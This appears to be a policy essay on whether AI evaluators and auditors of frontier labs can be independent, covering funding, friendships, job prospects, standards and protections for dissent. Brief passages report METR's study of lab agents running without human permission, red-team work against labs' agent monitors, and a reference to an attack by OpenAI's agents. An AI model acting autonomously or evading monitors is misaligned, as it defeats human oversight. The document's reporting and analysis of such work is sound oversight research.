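METR differs sharply from the old Gujarat system in one respect, because it takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore lose any one lab's goodwill without having to lay off staff.

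METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the labs. Gyges objects that this is the labs' main product and worth millions of dollars. An evaluator needs to run the models it is testing, but METR also uses the free access for its other research and engineering. The thief who stole some of METR's access in March 2026 was using roughly $10 million worth a year. METR could afford to pay that for a while, but would have less left for staff.

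The source of the donations is harder to assess. Gyges traces some of them back to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre that METR split from in 2023. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but admits there is no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

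METR bans gifts from lab employees but not from people who invest in labs or work for companies that do. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. These donations don't give Anthropic control over METR, and donors who worry about AI may well want harsh findings. But if much of the money for AI safety depends on Anthropic's share price, a finding that damaged the company would also reduce the funding available to METR and similar groups.

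Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to the old Gujarat system because Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Accenture and Anthropic are also business partners. In December 2025 they set up a joint group to sell Anthropic's models to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so losing the evaluation contract would barely affect it. But a public finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales to the clients it had advised to use Claude.

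On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from a network of evaluation groups called the AI Evaluator Forum. The letter does not mention Accenture, but one of its conditions, which Accenture does not meet, is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab.

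Accountants have faced the same conflict. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Later studies disagree about whether auditors with large consulting fees are usually more lenient. Congress banned most such consulting for audit clients in 2002, without waiting for the question to be settled.

### Friendship and familiarity

A director can have no financial or family tie to a company and still be the chief executive's friend. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005, looking for informal connections between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, home region, military background or acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also counted directors with at least two of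 these connections as dependent. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less, and performance had more effect on whether those executives kept their jobs.

These measures are crude, because people who share a university aren't necessarily friends. Chief executives with many connections may also differ from others in ways the data don't capture. But the Chinese studies found the same tendency in actual votes, where directors with such ties to a company's leaders dissented less.

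Overseers can also grow close to the people they check, even if they began as strangers. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and fewer when the factory paid for the inspection. The finding about repeat visits is weaker evidence than the evidence from Gujarat, because the factories may have fixed problems between visits.

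Rotation gives a better test because it changes the overseer on a schedule. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied China, where accounting firms must regularly change the partner in charge of a company's audit. Audits produced more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year, when that partner knew a successor would soon look at the same accounts, and again in the new partner's first year.

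In the United States, federal and state examiners also take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners seem to have been protecting their local economies. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones.

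METR has disclosed its staff's friendships with lab employees and its shared offices. Most of these ties predate the inspections. People who worry about AI risk have for years attended the same conferences, taken money from the same funders and moved between the same few organizations. Working inside a lab for months will create more ties. An evaluator who has lunch with the engineers every day will understand their work better, but will find it more unpleasant to accuse them of carelessness.

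### Hope of a later job

The evidence on bank examiners doesn't support the common assumption that inspectors go easy on companies that might hire them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, probably because banks then had greater need of people who understood the rules. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when enforcement was light. The study of alternating examiners also found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks.

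Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies. Elisabeth Kempf, by contrast, found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues.

These results can all be true. Someone who might work anywhere usually benefits from a reputation for rigor. Once a particular employer is interested, that employer's opinion matters more than anyone else's. The risk is therefore greatest when an overseer is already discussing a job with the company under review.

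During METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed in its report. The team was small, so one person could have affected the work significantly. The result doesn't look like a favour to Anthropic, since METR estimated a faster acceleration than the company had publicly admitted. But readers cannot know what the report would have contained without the job talks, and METR could have moved the evaluator to other work.

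This dependence is hard to avoid because few other employers pay as much for an evaluator's skills as labs do. It also affects people who aren't on nonprofit salaries. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, left Anthropic's trust for a job at the company.

### Needing information and another invitation

Bank supervisors can demand information by law, but some still behave as if they had to be polite to get it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that the bank's embedded supervisors, whom Amodei later cited as a model, deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. One person he interviewed had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the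 job.

Overseers without legal powers have more reason to be polite. Before 2000, American companies could brief stock analysts privately. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found that analysts who recommended a company's shares went on to forecast its earnings more accurately than analysts who issued unfavourable recommendations. The advantage disappeared after regulators banned these private briefings, which suggests that managers had been rewarding friendly analysts with information.

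METR has described the same pressure on its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR let any of them withdraw without the public learning of it, and mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions.

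METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim. Avoiding comparisons is more troubling, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company was the least safe.

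This kind of dependence can influence even an evaluator who wants nothing personally from the lab. Suppose an evaluator expects to write ten more reports on a lab, each equally valuable to the public, and publishing a certain criticism would add a 10% chance that the lab refuses all further access. Publishing it would then lose the public one report on average. An evaluator who cared only about the public would drop any criticism less valuable than one report, even if the lab never made a threat.

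If the evaluator applies this reasoning to every report, the later ones will lack their criticisms too, and will not be worth protecting. Having several evaluators does not solve this problem if they all reason the same way. As a reader commented under METR's summary of its pilot, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

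The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to write down what independence requires. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist that evaluators complete and publish. AEF-1 requires, among other things, that the developer not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR used it for the pilot, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it.

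Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, criticized the forum's members in one blog post and the standard in another. The later one, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through the standard looking for conflicts it would miss:

| Tie | What AEF-1 asks | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Do staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor? | Recent jobs, past consulting and job talks | A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its pilot, which covered OpenAI |
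| Control | Did the developer control the evaluator? | Control by a competitor, though the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI |
| Family | Do close relatives, such as a spouse, own shares? | A brother's or sister's shares | Bak-Coleman gives only an invented example |

The checklist's employment question has the clearest gap. METR correctly answered "No" to it for the Anthropic assessment, even though one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. Conflict rules in other fields normally cover the previous several years. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the 48 months before they submitted a paper. METR disclosed the job talks anyway, although the checklist didn't require it.

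Goodfire is a less obvious problem. Its shareholder Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the lab under review, and would, if anything, want Goodfire to be harsh. That bias could make OpenAI's staff less willing to talk freely, but it is not capture by OpenAI. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic has a say in how Goodfire is run.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, or with donors who hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A disclosure form could easily cover donors' stakes, but it can't do much about the hope of renewed access, which every evaluator has under a voluntary system. The forum at least recognizes this in a later letter, where it asks labs not to retaliate over unflattering findings and calls for funding that would continue if they did.

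*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman compares this to a network in which charities funded by BP's and Shell's investors pay for the groups that inspect the oil companies, and few people would call those inspectors independent. Under its own conflict policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts.

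The comparison with oil is persuasive about appearances, but many people who fund and staff AI evaluators entered the field because they thought the technology might be catastrophic, and people don't usually invest in oil for that reason. Their shared background could make them too quick to see catastrophe as well as too lenient with friends. It could also lead evaluators and labs to agree on which dangers deserve attention and to neglect the rest, a problem that no disclosure form would reveal.

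Other critics focus on the lack of enforceable rules. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Aswad, a law professor, has been in a similar position herself as a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would make it harder for a lab to present a brief review as a full audit.

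### The case for METR

METR's defenders can point out that few people are able to test a frontier model, and many of them learned how at a lab or have friends who work at one, so a rule against all such ties would exclude much of the available talent. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR would have even fewer if it hired only people without ties to the industry. This shortage explains why METR has conflicts of interest, but those conflicts can still do harm.

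METR also discloses its conflicts, often in more detail than anyone could have required. Most of the critics' best evidence comes from METR's own reports. But disclosure is an uncertain remedy. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when the estimators knew about this incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them permission. The warned estimators did not discount the advice enough and made worse estimates than those who had received no warning.

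The best defence of METR is that it has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately support it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been large. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected.

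Five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also warned that employees might feel pressure when the company follows up only with those whose answers imply more risk, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Its own tests reassured it, as did the model's months in public use without any credible report of it automating research.

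Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR also wrote a second version, which dropped two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. METR published both versions and recommended the harsher one, so readers could see what Anthropic's response had changed.

METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report was also critical. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have pointed this out without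 access to the private version. METR staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI trying to get past the systems that monitor AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

This record is hard to reconcile with Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check. A fully captured evaluator would not have told the public that Anthropic had miscounted its survey. But in both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither gave the company a reason to delay a release. METR may have agreed because the risk really was low, but nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's conclusions while most of the important evidence stays confidential. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers could expose the false reports by going back to the factory with their own instruments.

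## Where could enough qualified and independent people come from?

Checking METR's conclusions would take a second team with similar skills and access, and very few such teams exist. The labs need perhaps only a hundred overseers, and thousands of people already understand frontier models, but most of those people work for the labs.

### How many overseers the labs need

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX probably qualify. From January 2028, each covered company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic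 risks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a lab's auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint sales business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture. The lab may redact the audit report before publishing it, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

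New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Labs that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A lab can therefore go without outside testing if qualified evaluators are scarce.

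Prices give a rough idea of how many full-time specialists all this would take. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, puts a light audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one, lasting several months, at $1 million or more. Both figures are very uncertain. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, the light audit takes about one person-year and the deeper one two and a half. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, or roughly three a year. Suppose that six labs each keep up that pace:

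| Work | Full-time specialists per lab | Six labs |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded team as large as METR's at Anthropic | 6 | 36 |
| A light outside audit of each of three major models | 3 | 18 |
| One deeper audit a year | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total | 11.5 | 69 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that continuous auditing would cost several million dollars a year. At $4 million per lab, it would require 60 people instead of the 15 in the third row, raising the total to 114.

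Boards and trusts need people only part-time. If all six labs had four outside directors and five trustees, as Anthropic does at full strength, they would need 54 people, but most labs have no trustees. One or two AI experts per lab might be enough, or about a dozen in all. Even so, Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats empty for months.

### How many people could do the work

In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has said METR can raise the money to become many times larger but cannot find the people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a summary of a Business Insider interview with Barnes, reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

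The shortage shows in the size of some teams. One METR employee and one person from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

Not all new evaluators need years of experience at a lab. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers straight from leading PhD programmes and giving full-time jobs to some of its contractors. These recruits can learn to run tests fairly quickly, but learning when to distrust a lab's explanation probably takes longer. A team of recent graduates might also find it hard to contradict the lab's senior scientists.

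The labs are the largest pool. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it, 金融界 reports. If 5% of the signers became evaluators, they would fill 65 of the 69 jobs in the estimate. But they would have to give up a lab salary, which is much harder than signing a letter.

Many of these people also own shares in a lab. Nobody has published a count, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding every expert with shares could leave too few auditors. It recommends that the lead auditor hold no shares directly in the company being audited and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company such as OpenAI may struggle to sell their shares at short notice. Anthropic's stock market listing should make selling easier for its former staff, once any restrictions expire.

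Recent employment at a lab is another obstacle. Accountants use cooling-off periods, during which people who move between an auditor and a client may not work on that client's audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that where a long period would rule out too many people, someone who recently worked at a lab could do a narrow technical task under another person's direction. That seems a sensible compromise, provided the lead auditor knows enough to question the result.

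Evaluators also need income that doesn't depend too heavily on any one lab. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as dependent on any client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Even an organisation that audited all six labs for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% from each. That exceeds both limits, so it would need other work or another source of money.

### The dispute of September 2026

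In September 2026 the White House wanted the AI industry to find ways to police itself, but it was unclear who would do the checking. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading labs. Critics also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism.

METR was a main target of criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents was married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. This answers the objection about that investigation, but the investigator would have a clear conflict of interest in any future METR work on OpenAI.

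Companies and safety officials also replied that AI research had always been a small, close-knit field and that people from the labs were well suited to evaluating models. Christiano, for example, has worked at OpenAI, served on Anthropic's trust, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and founded the research centre from which METR later split. A rule against such connections would have excluded one of the field's most capable overseers. But if one person has ties to two labs, a regulator and an evaluator, outsiders can reasonably ask for somebody else to check the work.

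The two objections to METR also concern opposite biases. Having friends at a lab might make an evaluator too lenient, while believing that AI could cause a catastrophe might make it too harsh. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is evidence against the second worry. A team that included competent people who doubt the catastrophic risks would be harder to dismiss for either reason.

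Curi describes several alternatives. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many existing evaluations measured performance but not, for example, how often models write insecure software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. The labs have the expertise, but few would show their secrets to a competitor. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer. Carmack has the technical skill, but he founded an AI company in 2022 and could not personally examine six labs.

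A White House official told Curi that the labs should first agree on what they wanted. Evaluators had little official guidance in the meantime. In August, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Six sources of candidates

| Source | Knowledge of frontier models | Independence | Need for future work from labs | Freedom to dissent |
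|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Deep in some computer science departments, slight elsewhere | Good, unless they take industry money | Moderate, for research access and grants | High with tenure |
| Former officials and regulators | Usually slight, but they know institutions and secrecy | Good, unless they want a lab job | Low for the famous or retired | High |
| Former lab staff | The best | Weak, because of shares and friendships | High if they may want to return | Varies greatly |
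| Professional directors and executives | Usually slight | Mixed, since boards often pay in shares | Low | Moderate, because other executives offer them seats |
| Audit and consulting firms | Strong on security and controls, weaker on models | Weak if they sell other services to labs | Often high | Limited, because the firm can overrule its staff |
| Civil servants on secondment | Varies by agency | Strong towards labs, weak towards ministers | None if they return to their agency | Depends on the government |

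Professors whose research is closer to frontier models are likely to find a lab's goodwill more useful. Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard physicist on Anthropic's trust, does not depend on AI companies for his career, but he is not an AI researcher. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, knows the technology far better, but he also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems' safeguards and has labs among its natural customers.

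Former officials such as Ben Bernanke and Paul Nakasone have made serious decisions with secret and incomplete information, and they have little need of a lab's approval. But someone with a public career may still join the lab later, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did at Anthropic. Retired bank examiners or nuclear inspectors might suit embedded teams better than famous people would. They know how to ask for documents and recognize evasive answers, and a colleague could explain the technology to them.

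People leave labs for different reasons, so former staff vary most in their willingness to object. METR's *Beth Barnes* notes that Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR, which publicly disagrees with labs. The safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 have shown they will speak up, so OpenAI would be unlikely to choose them. A lab may more readily accept someone who left on good terms and hopes to return, but that person may be less useful to everyone else as an overseer.

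Reed Hastings and Bret Taylor have run large companies. They can tell whether a board is functioning and are wealthy enough not to need the fee. In the Chinese evidence, though, executives of other companies were the directors least likely to vote against management.

Audit and consulting firms have the staff to grow quickly. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three kinds. Testing a model's behaviour requires AI specialists, who are scarce. Checking the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, mostly requires ordinary security and IT audit skills. Checking who approves a release, and whether warnings reach the board, requires even less knowledge of AI. If conventional auditors did half of the 69 jobs in the estimate, the six labs would need about 35 specialists, roughly as many people as METR employs.

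A lab could also employ an internal auditor who reports to its board, and bring in outside specialists for the technical parts. Gomez and colleagues argue that this would protect secrets better than handing the whole job to an outside firm, but would be somewhat less independent. An internal auditor still works for the lab, so they could not replace an independent overseer, but they could give outside directors a source of information other than management.

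Civil servants have the least reason to please a lab, but they may have to please a government, as the US centre for testing AI shows. In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, ordered the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Mahasenan, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, 2026). By November the tiny centre still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, but a civil servant who finds a danger at the centre cannot count on the public hearing about it.

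### Who should choose them?

Labs choose their own evaluators today, and the Illinois act lets them choose their own auditors. Letting labs choose is quick, and a lab is more likely to cooperate with people it trusts with its secrets. But it also lets a lab avoid strict reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the practice has caused recurring problems in other industries, as it did with Gujarat's factory auditors.

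Sitting overseers choose their successors at Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, which reduces management's influence. But they may overlook skills they lack themselves. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's trust had no AI safety specialist, and nobody outside the trust could appoint one.

An outside body could propose candidates. In England and Wales, the Judicial Appointments Commission recommends one candidate for most judgeships, and the responsible official needs a reason to refuse. A national academy of engineering could do something similar for a lab's safety committee. The committee's independence would depend largely on who appointed the nominators, and an academy whose members consult for labs would reintroduce ties to the industry.

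Governments can give their appointees legal powers that no lab can revoke, but politics can affect whom they appoint. In April 2026 the Trump administration changed a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the federal testing centre, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its AI. It is fair to be cautious about a candidate because they recently worked at a lab, but not because the government is in a dispute with that lab.

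Random assignment from an approved list keeps auditors from winning work by courting a lab, because the lab doesn't choose its next auditor. It was one of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign credit rating agencies to certain bonds, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. A drawback of assignment is that auditors can't win more work by doing a better job. It also needs a long list, because if only three teams can examine a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to draw from.

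The best way to choose evaluators and auditors may be to draw them at random from a list that an outside body maintains, and to let the lab reject one name. Commercial arbitration already uses a similar method, in which each side strikes names from a list. A single rejection would protect a lab from a team it had good reason to distrust without letting it reject team after team until it got the most lenient one. A random draw suits boards less well, because directors need complementary skills and have to work together for years.

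### A professional body for AI auditors

Someone would have to decide who qualifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties, so a biosecurity expert would not need to master cybersecurity. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

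The model for a board that inspects AI evaluators is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. From 2015, former board employees at the accounting firm KPMG helped the firm learn which of its audits the board was about to inspect, and KPMG staff revised their paperwork in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct. The AI board would probably exchange staff with the evaluators it inspected even more often, because both would hire from the same few hundred people.

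The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that are likely to seek accreditation. They know the work best, but existing practitioners can also write entry rules that keep newcomers out, which would worsen the shortage. People from other fields, and probably some of METR's critics, would need to help write the standards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends stricter independence at higher levels of assurance. At the second of its four levels, auditors would observe cooling-off periods and avoid relying on one client. At the third, someone other than the lab would have to pay them. The paper calls for progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026, but Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly that autumn.

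### Private overseers with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify labs. Joining would be voluntary. A lab that met the higher standard of care set by its overseer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different methods. These bodies could also pay experts more than a civil service can. But competition did not keep the credit rating agencies strict once bond issuers were paying them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, and these would have to be strong, because a lab that picked a lenient overseer would get both an easy inspection and legal protection.

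A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Under either system, the government could revoke an auditor's licence for poor work, but the lab would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and the state has no list of approved auditors. Until somebody creates one, each lab will decide which firms meet the law's test of competence.

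## What would let an overseer dissent and keep the job?

Choosing overseers well achieves little if the lab can punish the ones who object. Some protections reduce what an overseer personally loses by objecting. Others raise *q*, the chance that dissent changes the outcome. Still others give the overseer proof of having objected, which increases the penalty they avoid if the trouble becomes public.

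Most of these protections already exist somewhere. American independent agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, and Meta's Oversight Board are useful comparisons. The board is a group of outside experts who can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram.

### Long terms and protection from removal

An overseer with a long fixed term risks less by dissenting, provided nobody can end the term early over a disagreement. Caputo, who proposes similar protection for safety teams inside labs, notes that the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and that the president can remove them only for cause. At many agencies, the permitted causes are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance.

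Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), they can lose their seats early only for breaking a code of conduct, never for how they decided a case. Members who have done their work and want another term get it automatically. Automatic renewal matters because the hope of reappointment discouraged Chinese directors from dissenting. A single long term removes that hope altogether. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve one eight-year term.

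Anthropic's trustees are less secure. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, criticize the trust's one-year terms, its unpublished agreement and shareholders' power to override the trust. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so it is unsurprising that they recommend its model, but they are right that a year is short. A trustee who objects to a decision may need colleagues' votes for another term within months.

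Protection from removal also depends on who enforces it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* recommends requiring both a special majority and a special reason to remove a member. At Meta's Oversight Board, two-thirds of the members can seek a colleague's removal, but the trustees, whom Meta chooses, can also remove a member on their own if they find a breach of the code of conduct.

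Even a statute can fail to protect an overseer's job. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for cause. According to the termination letters quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities." Both sued, but Bedoya later left the case to look for other work. A court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

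On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal without cause by six votes to three, overruling a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, it narrowly upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the court voted five to four to let one governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office during her lawsuit.

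The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a private company from protecting its overseers. But it shows how long an overseer may have to fight a dismissal. Directors of Delaware companies have an advantage over most overseers because a court there can quickly decide who validly holds a board seat. If a lab broke its contract with an evaluator, the evaluator would probably get money rather than renewed access.

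The Congressional Research Service also describes quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting when too few members are present. A lab could similarly require, say, three trust-elected directors to take part in any vote on a major release. Management would then gain little by driving them out. But an ordinary vacancy, like the long one on Anthropic's board, could delay a harmless release.

### A budget the lab cannot cut

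An overseer with a secure post can still lose the staff and money needed to do the work. A separate budget makes dissent less risky for the overseer, whose pay no longer depends on the lab's goodwill, and it raises *q* by paying for investigations. The Federal Reserve does not need money from Congress because it earns interest on government securities. Caputo suggests supporting labs' safety teams from a set-aside fund that would not depend on the company's growth. Paying factory auditors in Gujarat from a central fund was one of the changes that made them more truthful.

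Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust. The trust funds a separate company, which employs the board's staff and signs contracts with its members. Meta paid for at least six years in advance and cannot take the money back. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), members' pay cannot depend on what they decide.

The weakness is that Meta decides how much to give the Oversight Board next. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, by April 2026 it had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected layoffs. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases, which weakens an overseer even if its budget stays the same.

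Reuters reports that in May Meta agreed to add $13 million, less than half a year's funding under the 2024 promise. Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would secure the board's work through 2028. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had so far transferred only part of the 2028 money. The board also wanted to work for AI companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta, but Meta had not moved forward with the necessary changes to the board's legal documents.

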